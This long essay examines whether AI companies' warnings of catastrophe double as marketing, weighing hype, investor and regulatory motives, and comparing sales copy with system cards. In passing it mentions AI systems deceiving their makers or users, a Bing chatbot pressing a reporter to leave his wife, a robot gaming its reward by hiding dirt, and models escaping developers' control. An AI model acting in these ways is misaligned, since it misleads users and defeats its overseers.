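On the evidence so far, attention to AI risk does not follow Gartner's curve. There have been several bursts of alarm about different subjects, triggered by a statistical estimate, a popular product followed by open letters, and a resignation. When one burst faded, concern about the same subject did not recover slowly and steadily. The public became alarmed again when something new happened.

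The hype cycle's last phase, the plateau of productivity, has no clear equivalent for a risk. For a technology, it means that many companies use it and profit from it. The closest equivalent for a risk would be that regulators and engineers manage it routinely, as they do with the dangers of flying. Attention might then be low because the precautions work, but it could equally be low because people have got bored, and the curve would look the same in either case.

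The evidence that alarm about AI moves in waves is thin. The newspaper counts come from three American papers and end in 2024, and the view count for Coxon's post covers one message over one day. Testing the idea would require counting articles about particular dangers, using the same coding rules, from 2013 to the present.

### Losing interest is not a refutation

The dip in attention in 2021 and 2022 is a good reason not to treat falling attention as proof that a claim was wrong. Much of the talk about hype does this. During the dip, some commentators wondered whether AI was entering another "winter", a period of disappointment like earlier ones. Newspapers dwelt on what the systems could not do, which was fair because the systems were clumsy. But the disappointment was a poor guide to the next products, since ChatGPT came out a few months after the end of the year that Vicsek and colleagues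 studied.

The jobs scare faded without anyone settling the question. The drop from 47% to 9% was a real correction that came from using a better unit of analysis. But both figures estimated what machines could technically do, not how many people would lose their jobs, and both relied on judgements about the technology of the time. Frey and Osborne had found that better-paid and better-educated workers were the least exposed. Language models now write software, draft documents and do much other office work, so the worry has returned for many of the people the original estimate reassured. Neither figure is much use for estimating how many of them will be replaced.

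Claims about extinction are even harder to refute by waiting. Suppose a reader gives equal odds to two views, one that the chance of catastrophe over the next decade is 10% and the other that it is zero. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, she should still put 47% on the first view (0.9 divided by 1.9), because it gave that outcome a 90% chance. If the risk is spread evenly over the decade, one year without a catastrophe should move her only from 50% to about 49.7%. Other evidence could move her much further, such as a model that escapes its developers' control or a method that reliably prevents this. But if the public has forgotten the September warnings by next autumn, that will be almost no reason to think Hubinger's estimate was too high.

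## How a warning can work as a promise

Whatever Hubinger's estimate is worth as a forecast, it also implies that his employer, Anthropic, is building something extraordinarily powerful. Critics of the industry think that this implication is good for business. Pieced together from several of them, the argument runs like this:

1. Anyone who warns that a technology could cause a catastrophe also claims that it is, or soon will be, very powerful.
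2. That claim attracts investors and engineers.
3. The company that gives the warning comes to look like the only competent guardian of the technology.
4. Lawmakers then write rules that suit the company.

Few critics defend all four steps. Serazio's view that a warning can be both alarm and advertising depends only on the first two, and he allows that the executives may not intend the advertising. The steps need to be checked separately because the evidence for the later ones is weaker.

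### Danger as a sign of power

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and repeats hype. If a firm tells advertisers that its software can make anyone buy anything, a critic who accuses the firm of controlling people's minds is repeating the sales pitch as if it were true. Nobody examines the claim, because promoter and critic agree on it. Executives who warn about their own products differ slightly because they supply both the claim and the fear. The word better fits journalists and campaigners who repeat such warnings without asking whether the technology can do what the warnings imply.

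Some worries make the people who voice them look good. David Brock called these "wishful worries", problems that "it would be nice to have", in a line quoted in Bareis's *Ask Me Anything* (2026). Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, played a good example in his podcast episode *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (2026). Altman was wondering how to share out the proceeds once AI does everything, and said he would rather have an ownership share than a monthly cheque. A company would face that problem only if its AI were about to do everything. Brock's phrase fits extinction less well, since nobody would like to have that problem, though a company might like people to think it has the power that extinction presupposes.

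The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, writing in 2007 about human enhancement, described how this kind of speculation gains force. A speaker says, for example, that if machines come to outwit their makers, then governments need an agency to control them. The listener starts thinking about the agency and stops asking whether machines will outwit their makers. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". According to Audétat, some scholars of nanotechnology similarly asked whether their own ethical studies of implausible devices lent those devices credibility.

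Nordmann's objection is good against a warning whose author never says how likely the condition is, but weaker when the author does. People can take precautions without dropping the "if", as they do when they insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Hubinger gave a probability for his condition, and a reader can at least dispute that estimate.

A warning promotes a product when the harm would come from too much ability rather than from a defect. Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it. He means to show how strangely the AI companies behave, but the comparison also shows why their warnings could benefit them when Ford's would not. A fire is no evidence that a truck is good, whereas a model that could break into any bank's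 computers must be very capable.

Audétat's history of the scare about jobs fits this distinction. Talk of machines that could do everybody's work helped AI win attention and money for about four years. Then, in March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over political misuse of Facebook data broke the same month. The crash was certainly bad publicity, but Audétat's claim that these events ended the excitement almost overnight is too strong, because the newspaper counts by Vicsek and colleagues kept rising until 2019.

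He also offers an explanation for why gloomy stories did so well. Until the mid-1990s, promoters justified research mainly by economic growth. When that argument became less persuasive, they promised cures for cancer and an end to ageing, but those promises eventually became too optimistic to believe. As nanotechnology lost its appeal around 2010, investors turned to AI and to the word "disruption". A gloomy forecast can promote a technology better than a cheerful one because it sounds less like an advertisement.

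Gloomy stories also compete well for people's attention, which is fixed while the supply of stories keeps growing. In 2014 the Pew Research Center published a report in which experts expected AI to create enough jobs to balance the losses. The press hardly noticed it, but widely repeated Frey and Osborne's figure of 47%. In 2017 two Stanford scholars presented themselves as whistleblowers and announced their own result as a warning that software could now guess from a photograph whether someone was gay.

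Audétat argues from examples and did not model how the 47% figure spread. A striking number may spread widely whether it is hopeful or alarming. Still, the first step of the argument holds for warnings about excessive ability, though a warning about a model that does not exist yet is weak evidence about the product on sale today. Serazio's joke that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails depends on the listener treating the future model and the current product as the same.

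### The excitement over ChatGPT

Jascha Bareis, of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, studied how fear and promotion mixed from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to August 2024. He read the websites of six chatbots, including older versions from the Internet Archive; the posts, blogs and interviews of 17 prominent figures, among them Altman, Elon Musk, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; and 86 *New York Times* articles. He coded the metaphors, motifs and storylines in this material and found four building blocks.

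Bareis uses "strategic ignorance" for the presentation of chatbots as sources of knowledge when their designers had trained them to produce likely sequences of words, as when OpenAI invited visitors to "Ask me anything". "The weird and eerie" covers the alarm over chatbots that seemed to have wills of their own, such as Microsoft's Bing, which urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. "The battle" is the story of technology giants at war with one another, which came more from the newspaper than from the executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. The last block, "crossing the line of the normal", is talk of an apocalypse or an almost religious calling. Bareis puts the two open letters of 2023 here and treats them as the peak of the frenzy.

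Bareis gives good evidence that fear and enthusiasm circulated together, as when Musk called ChatGPT "scary good". But the study does not show that fear caused the excitement, and it reports that ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, before either letter appeared, which suggests otherwise. The choice of people is also a problem. Bareis picked the most influential and most invested figures by following who referred to whom, so the list groups prominent people with different interests and opinions, such as Hinton and Bengio, who warn about AI, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wrote a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

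Two of his judgements need more than public texts to support them. He defines hype as the staging of a value that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", and he thinks the value of chatbots is implausible largely because they work by statistics and don't understand what they write. That was easier to believe of ChatGPT in 2022 than of the models of 2026, now that OpenAI has solved a Millennium Problem. He also borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. Whether an executive cares is a fact about his mind, which is hard to establish by coding his blog posts.

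### Investors and engineers

A claim of danger might attract investment because of how venture capitalists make money. They buy shares in risky young firms, expect most to fail, and need a few to grow enormously. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty is useful to such investors. He coins the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and sweeping that nobody can check them today. This keeps excitement going longer than ordinary hype would. His case study is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can.

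Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the uncertainties about AGI into two groups. The first covers what the term means, what people would use the technology for, when it would arrive and what it would be worth. The second covers its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, ethics and human survival. Promoters fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined machines and scenarios that borrow the authority of science. Vagueness helps promoters because they can redefine the product after a failure and carry on, which is harder to do with a narrowly defined product such as insulin.

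On this account, the danger of extinction need not put investors off, because it makes the stakes look larger and lets them present a gamble as a duty to humanity. The paper is theoretical, however, and does not connect any particular investment to any particular warning. Neither does the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. It argued in 2025 that people who promote AI and people who fear extinction from it share the same picture of an all-powerful machine, and it compared the second group to someone who draws more readers to a story by trying to suppress it.

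The most concrete evidence is Anthropic's valuation, which Newport says passed a trillion dollars after the company presented its Claude Mythos Preview as a threat to computer security everywhere. He thinks the alarm contributed a lot to that valuation, but investors would have valued a model with those abilities highly even if Anthropic had announced it in positive terms.

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied to the whole argument in December 2024, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He reasoned that if fear served the industry, its richest companies would spread it. He collected their leaders' statements and found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who had said outright that AI might end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia,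 which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

So a company does not need fear to get rich from AI. Fear may still have helped the younger companies, whose leaders did sign the extinction statement and which had to raise money without Meta's profits. Lovely partly concedes this, writing that if the companies ever needed doomsday talk to attract investors and engineers, they no longer do. A reader of the essay suggested another explanation for the split, which is that companies that benefit from freely available models have reason to call them safe, while a company that sells access to its own has reason to say the most powerful ones are too dangerous to give away.

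Lovely also points out that the warnings are older than the companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no product yet, so he can hardly have been promoting one. This is strong evidence that the belief came first, but it doesn't show how the same warnings affected the company once it existed. Altman himself saw no conflict between the danger and the business. In June 2015 he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, and that there would be "great companies" first.

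Newport is dismissive of the warnings but has a similar view of their origin. He traces them to a circle of engineers and writers, mostly around San Francisco, who from the 2000s tried to reason more carefully about rare disasters. Their main tool was expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. By that measure, an asteroid strike may deserve as much concern as a hurricane, and so may a superintelligent machine. OpenAI grew out of this circle. Newport thinks that when ChatGPT arrived, its makers kept talking the way everyone they knew talked and had no plan to move markets.

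This makes the effect on recruitment easier to believe than the effect on investors. If many of the best engineers came from a culture that took extinction seriously, a company that expressed the same concern would have been an attractive employer, especially if the concern was sincere. Newport lists recruitment among the possible motives in his essay.

Companies seem to prefer cheerful messages in their advertising. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with products that help to organise book clubs and write fan letters. Some people warn investors to keep them away. According to a 2026 account by the advocacy group Encode AI, two former OpenAI employees and several non-profits wrote to prospective investors in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which had bought his AI company, xAI. They argued that xAI's safety record was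 a risk that the share price did not reflect. They evidently did not expect warnings of danger to raise the price.

### The guardian and the rules

The case for the last two steps depends on a comparison with tobacco. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, begins in December 1953, when executives of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They called for more research rather than disputing the findings directly. Other industries copied them, and in March 2026 experts for Meta and YouTube were still telling a court that the evidence about addictive design was too weak.

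Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies invented the reverse of the tobacco industry's strategy. Tobacco firms sowed doubt about harm that was already happening, while AI firms stress harm that might happen later. He notes that even the nuclear industry, which could cause a catastrophe, always played down that possibility. He thinks talk of the future let AI companies argue that only they could control their creations. He also thinks it made present problems look small, a claim that needs its own evidence.

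Kayser-Bril's best evidence is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave to the European Parliament in September 2023. She repeated the sentence on extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Documents on AI risk from the American government in 2016 and the Commission in 2021 had not mentioned the collapse of society. Kayser-Bril adds that within months of the speech von der Leyen was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned any of this at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

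The speech shows that politicians can adopt a company's description of danger together with its preferred remedy. But officials who accepted that the danger was real did not always choose the companies to guard against it. Bareis reports that the Commission appointed Bengio to chair work on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio is an academic, and Lovely cites him as a prominent person who warns about AI but has no financial interest in playing the risks up or down.

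California offers a better test of whether the rules suit the companies. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft a bill there, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing and made large developers legally liable for catastrophes. OpenAI and Google, whose AI chiefs had signed the statement, lobbied against the bill, as did Meta, whose leaders had not signed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings were a scheme to obtain regulation.

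A more modest version of the claim is still plausible. Warnings may help companies win trust and voluntary arrangements, which they like, but later lead to binding duties, which they resist. That would resemble the promise-requirement cycle, in which those who make a promise cannot choose all the obligations it brings.

Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. Newport writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, put Anthropic's new models on an export-control list, which forced the company to disable access for a time. He thinks this was partly a response to Anthropic's own talk of danger. He also expects reports that dwell on a product's dangers to appear in future lawsuits against its maker. Zuckerberg seems to have foreseen the political risk. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, cited by Lovely, he met Musk in 2014 to persuade him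 to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

### Did the companies stop frightening people?

If fear helps sell AI, we would expect companies to keep using it, but in the spring of 2026 several seemed to stop. In April OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). A poll had found that 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. A week earlier a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the police found a manifesto about human extinction.

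The executives then softened their forecasts about jobs. On 26 May Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026) links this admission to plans to sell shares to the public. Amodei, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, now said that if machines did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% to fill their time. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that office work would be fully automated within 18 months. In June he said he had meant individual tasks, not whole professions, according to Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026).

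The reports agree on what these men said, but much of their explanation of why is guesswork. Il Post quotes a consultant, Bob Hutchins, who told *Business Insider* that a company cannot go public by selling the collapse of society. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) says investors asked founders, off the record, to stop terrifying their customers, citing Newport. On his podcast of 7 May, Newport did suggest that people from Wall Street had asked the executives what they thought they were doing, but he introduced this as speculation. None of these accounts includes confirmation from a banker or an investor.

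Altman gave a different reason, that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level jobs than he expected. Rogelberg cites supporting evidence from the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change since 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from the most exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Altman added that the danger might still arrive. His correction is reasonable, and the coming share sale does not make it false.

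The companies also differed in what they said about jobs. In the week of Altman's interview, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The softening applied only to jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight around the start of June in which both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released new flagship models, and filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The September warnings followed three months later.

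So the companies played down job losses but kept talking about loss of control. Perhaps fear helps them only when the danger seems remote. Customers and voters can picture losing a job, and in one poll half of Americans feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work. Losing control of a superintelligence is harder to picture and more flattering to whoever builds it. Or perhaps the executives believe loss of control is the larger danger and would have warned of it whatever the bankers thought. The events of 2026 fit both explanations, but not the simple claim that fear of AI helps companies sell it.

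Critics also weaken their case when they count both alarm and reassurance as marketing. Il Post does this, and it may be right, since companies do change their pitch. But then no statement by an executive could count against the theory, so it needs some other observation that could.

### Signs of sincerity

A motive does not settle whether a claim is true. Surgeons earn money from operations, but some patients do need them. Lovely similarly argues that a conflict of interest does not by itself discredit AI executives, and that their arguments should be judged on their merits. Motive matters when readers cannot check a claim and must take it partly on trust. It then helps to ask whether someone who did not believe the warning would have been just as likely to give it.

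Specific warnings are riskier to fake because tests or events can prove them wrong, but they may also be better advertisements. An announcement that a model finds software flaws that human experts missed is both a warning to the public and a description of a feature. Specificity is therefore better evidence that the speaker is willing to be held to a claim than that the speaker is worried.

Giving something up is better evidence that a speaker believes a warning. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by resigning when he did. Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and now runs an AI company. Kayser-Bril says none of the executives who signed it kept to it. Newport argues from such behaviour that either the companies believe their warnings, and should stop building at once and lobby for others to stop, or they do not, and are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for their shareholders'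 benefit.

Anthropic's paper *When AI Builds Itself* offers a third possibility. As Newport summarises it, the company would favour slowing down if everyone could, but sees little point in stopping while less cautious developers carry on. The reasoning is coherent, and also very convenient for the company. One way to test it is to see how a company responds to a proposed rule that would also bind its rivals. A developer that truly feared being the only one to slow down should welcome such a rule, or at least try to repair it. By that standard, OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047 counts against them, unless their objections to the details were good ones, and Lovely thinks few were.

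Timing helps in judging whether a warning is a sales pitch when the speaker has nothing to sell yet, as with Altman's warning in 2015. It helps much less once a company is nearly always launching a model or raising money, because almost any warning will then coincide with a sale. Whether the company goes ahead with the sale is a better sign. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reports that in September 2026 Altman called a stock-market listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic pursued one at a valuation of $2 trillion despite calls for a pause in development. Putting off a listing has a financial cost, though companies also do it when they expect a poor price.

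Agreement from experts with nothing to gain is the most useful sign, because it is evidence that the warning is true as well as that the speaker means it. Bengio's view should therefore count for more than Altman's. But it is hard to find enough such experts and to ask them the right question. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce AGI. That was in early 2025, before much of the recent progress, and the question was about capability rather than danger. Disinterested experts also disagree with one another. Bengio thinks that AI could drive humanity extinct, while Senén Barro, who also has no company to promote, dismissed the alarm of September 2026.

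## How AI developers write about frontier risks

Arguments about why executives warn of danger tend to rest on a few famous remarks. Three academic studies instead examine how collections of company texts describe risk and assign responsibility for it. All three use critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that looks for how wording and omissions support somebody's power. This method can reveal habits of writing that a casual reader would miss, but it can't establish whether a statement is accurate. None of the researchers asked readers how they interpreted the texts.

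### What companies mean by safety

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tell the public about safety. They chose the companies by their share of the chatbot market, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed business customers. They used Google to search each company's website for the words harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility. They worked from the top 25 results for each company and excluded duplicates, documents by outside authors and anything irrelevant to safety, such as marketing.

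The researchers finished collecting in July 2025 with 75 documents. Of these, 38 were updates, meaning blog-style posts about matters such as a policy change or a new committee. Another 28 were opinion or perspective pieces, and nine offered help or research. The collection is a fair sample of what a curious member of the public would find, but a search engine's ranking determined which documents were included. The researchers also set no date limit, so one OpenAI text still describes GPT-4 as the company's latest model. Much of what they report about Google comes from a single document, which they cite more than a dozen times.

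De drafted a list of codes, or labels for recurring content such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", from a random selection of the documents. De and Lima revised the list together, separately coded five more random documents from each company, revised the list again, and repeated the exercise. De then coded all 75 documents for style and content, and the team looked for shared assumptions and omissions across the results. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretations and do not generalise.

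Their main finding concerns the difference between responsibility, which they use to mean what people should do to prevent harm, and accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies write a great deal about responsibility and assign it to many groups. Google calls developers the front line against bad actors, but it also wants concrete guidance from governments and civil society, and wants users not to trust an AI system more than it deserves. OpenAI goes furthest, declaring that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in somebody else's interest, but a duty to all of humanity leaves it unclear whom an injured person could sue.

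Spreading responsibility is not suspicious in itself. Car makers share it with drivers and road builders, and courts have long experience deciding who pays after a crash. Google's position on liability therefore matters more than its language about shared effort. Google advises governments to leave liability law alone until thorough research shows that contract, tort and other existing law has failed. So at least part of what De and colleagues call unclear accountability is a definite legal preference that Google states openly.

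The companies also describe the regulation they would support. Anthropic asks for rules that are "as surgical as possible" and impose no burdens unrelated to the risk at issue. It argues that pointless rules would discredit efforts to prevent catastrophe. In the same document it urges governments to act promptly, so its request for surgical rules is not simply a way to avoid regulation.

Google holds that self-regulation, alone or shared with government, works best in the great majority of cases. But it makes an exception for uses of AI that would transform society, because leaving those decisions to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues read this exception as a way for Google to keep control over everything else. It could as easily be a real concession, and their method can't distinguish the two readings. Google's lobbying against SB 1047 is better evidence of what the company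 wants.

The companies describe a wide range of risks, from biased answers and misinformation to bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers. They present safety as a cycle of testing a model, releasing it, watching how people use it and making corrections. OpenAI justifies this approach by saying that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". De and colleagues object that such language leaves room for failure, since a company that has said it cannot foresee every misuse can treat the next one as a lesson.

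OpenAI is right about the limits of laboratory testing. Those limits are a good reason to release a chatbot gradually when the likely errors are small and reversible, but a poor one when the feared error is a catastrophe, because there may be no chance to correct it. Yet the companies argue for learning from gradual release while also warning of catastrophe. A developer that takes its worst risks seriously needs to explain which mistakes it can safely learn from, and the safety frameworks, with their thresholds, are an attempt to do so.

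Much of this writing is also meant to show that the company is fit to be in charge. OpenAI says in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effect on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Here the company itself makes the guardian argument described in the critics' case. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee, it listed the experts who would advise the committee, including a retired general. The board members leading the committee included Altman, whose decisions the committee would presumably have to examine.

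Developers also compare AI with older technologies. Anthropic points out that nuclear power stations monitor radiation constantly and that new aircraft undergo extensive flight tests. Google refers to genetic engineering, in vitro fertilisation and space exploration, and cites the Outer Space Treaty as a model of international cooperation. It also uses everyday examples, such as a cleaning robot that learns to hide dirt under the carpet because its makers rewarded it for removing visible dirt.

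De and colleagues think these metaphors give the companies authority and make the danger seem both vast and manageable. They seem right about the tone, but the comparisons with nuclear power and aviation could also embarrass the companies. In those industries a public inspector can close a reactor or ground an aircraft even if its maker objects, and anyone who accepts the analogy will want to know who has that power over AI.

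### Two essays and a Senate hearing

Most of these documents present a company's position. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, by Emilio Barkett of Columbia University, compares two essays that chief executives published on their personal websites in September and October 2024. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about ten thousand. Barkett treats both as vanguard visions in Hilgartner's sense and finds the same four moves in each.

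The first step is what Barkett calls self-exemption, in which the writer denies being a prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei explains that he has avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and he dislikes leaders who talk as if guiding their people to salvation. He then predicts cures for most infectious diseases, a doubling of the human lifespan, and a lasting victory for liberal democracy that he calls "eternal 1991". Altman limits his disclaimer to one sentence, in which he grants that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story".

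Barkett also uses the term "teleological naturalization" to mean presenting advanced AI as the next step in history when it is the result of particular people's decisions. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of research in three words, "deep learning worked". That phrase leaves out everybody who chose, paid for and built the technology, though it is not a passive construction, as Barkett calls it. Amodei argues that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI can get it there sooner.

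In a qualified acknowledgment, the writer admits a problem and immediately explains why it will be overcome. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, then estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

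The last move is to imply that the writer's company is necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei names Anthropic only twice in ten thousand words. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, with nothing to mark the shift.

The case for qualified acknowledgment is the weakest. Barkett proposes judging whether an admission is sincere by whether it narrows the claims that follow, which is a fair test. Altman's single sentence of acknowledgment fails it. Amodei's five limits seem to pass, since they are his reasons for predicting decades' worth of progress instead of something even faster, though he loosens them by saying he is open to a thousand years' worth.

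Barkett argues that two rival companies with different cultures would not write so alike unless their position led them to, but allows that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. The study has no comparison text from outside the industry, such as an optimistic essay by a scientist with no commercial interest in AI, so it is hard to know whether the four moves are specific to AI companies or common to hopeful essays in general. Both texts are also mainly about benefits. Amodei wrote that he had concentrated on risks until then, so his essay shows little about how he writes when he is warning people.

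*Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, deals more directly with the warnings. It examines only OpenAI, through Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two video interviews from the same year, and the safety pages of the company's website as of June 2024. Molina Avila used a method that the linguist Ruth Wodak developed for studying discriminatory language. Researchers who use it ask how speakers name people and things, what qualities they attribute to them, what arguments they use and from what perspective, and whether they intensify or soften what they say.

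A study of OpenAI's words found that the company says AI will solve humanity's greatest problems and may also cause a catastrophe. The study concludes that the emphasis on future disaster may divert attention from bias, disinformation and economic disruption, but studying OpenAI's words alone cannot settle how they affect audiences.

Molina Avila's sample also favours the finding. She found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks", and a preliminary look at the company's communications had already suggested that catastrophe predominated. Her study therefore shows how OpenAI talks about risk when risk is the subject, but not how much of what the company says is about danger. She also did not set out to compare her sources with one another, so she leaves open whether Altman described the danger differently to senators and to website visitors.

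### The same model for buyers and for specialists

None of these studies compares a company's sales copy with its technical reporting on the same product. Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 is a useful test case because it covers one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use and has safeguards that restrict its help with cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

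Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with achievements. In testing before release, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. The next paragraph gives misuse as the reason for selling two versions. Anthropic writes that "strong" safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Figures for speed and price follow.

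On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic is blunter about the harms, writing that the model's abilities "could be misused to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons". It gives no probability, and the sentence appears in the frequently asked questions at the bottom of the page, below the test scores and the space for customers' comments. If fear were the main sales pitch, the warning would probably be nearer the top.

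A table further up the page compares the model's scores with those of its rivals. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is therefore promoting the same skill that it describes as a danger at the bottom of the page. This is the clearest case so far of a warning that also serves as a claim of ability, because the company makes both statements to the same reader. However, the scores are for the restricted version, which most buyers cannot get.

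The system card for the same model contains much less flattering results. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its account of an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on two technical scenarios, one about rare earths and one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

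Those numbers suggest a powerful assistant, though participants' guesses about what they could have done alone are weak evidence. The other findings suggest the opposite. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model. For example, the model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

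By contrast, Anthropic tells buyers on the product page that the model can devise new analytical methods for difficult physics computations, checks its own work, and flags results that do not reproduce. Both accounts may be true, since the tasks were different. But a laboratory deciding how much to trust the model's research ideas needs to know that the model misjudges how new those ideas are, and the product page has only a note that the card covers safety results in depth.

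The sales copy also states achievements in the plain present tense and uses "could" only for harms, whereas in the card Anthropic qualifies the achievements too. It also qualifies the failures, writing that the participants' operational problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability and came partly from the products and tools around it. Although this would be an excuse in an advertisement, it is a caution in a risk assessment, because a clumsy interface could make a model look safer than it is.

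The sales copy gives the impression that the model is extraordinary and that Anthropic has dealt with the dangers, although the company will sometimes pass a question about biology or cybersecurity to a weaker model. The biology passages in the card suggest that the model greatly speeds up skilled people and still produces mostly unworkable plans, but is getting better. Compared with the sales copy, the card makes this model seem less impressive and gives more reason to worry about future ones.

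The texts also differ in who is expected to act. On the product page, Anthropic asks customers to act, for example by applying for verification if the safeguards block legitimate work, or by accepting that it will by default keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. In its system cards, the company often commits to act itself. In the card for an earlier version, Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic admitted shortcomings in child safety and said it would address them when training future models. Companies also use system cards to promote their products. The same card reported the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

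OpenAI's general safety statement, which De and colleagues quote at length, differs from both the sales copy and the card. In it, OpenAI asks policymakers and AI providers to work out how to govern the technology worldwide, and writes that everyone affected should have a significant say in how AI develops. The most concrete figure in the statement is the more than six months that staff spent making GPT-4 safer after training. Readers cannot tell from that figure whether the work was enough. Anthropic's feasibility score of 3 out of 10 at least measures a result, which outside experts could check by grading the same reports.

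Small changes of wording matter in system cards, though they rarely do in advertising. Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5 included a paragraph on alignment, placed between a scientific feat and comments from early customers. It described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, as "low". The system card separately rated the alignment risk, meaning the chance of serious harm. Its executive summary at first gave this risk as "low" too. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document, according to the change log of a later version (Anthropic, 2026).

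In the next card, for the 5.1 models in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk to "low rather than very low", saying it had become less certain after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. In November, Mowshowitz noted that the rating was still "low" and tentatively agreed with it. So "low" was reassuring in a launch post in June, an error in a card that same month, and a sign of increased concern by September. Readers could not follow these changes from the launch posts alone, and even the cards do not give a number for "low".

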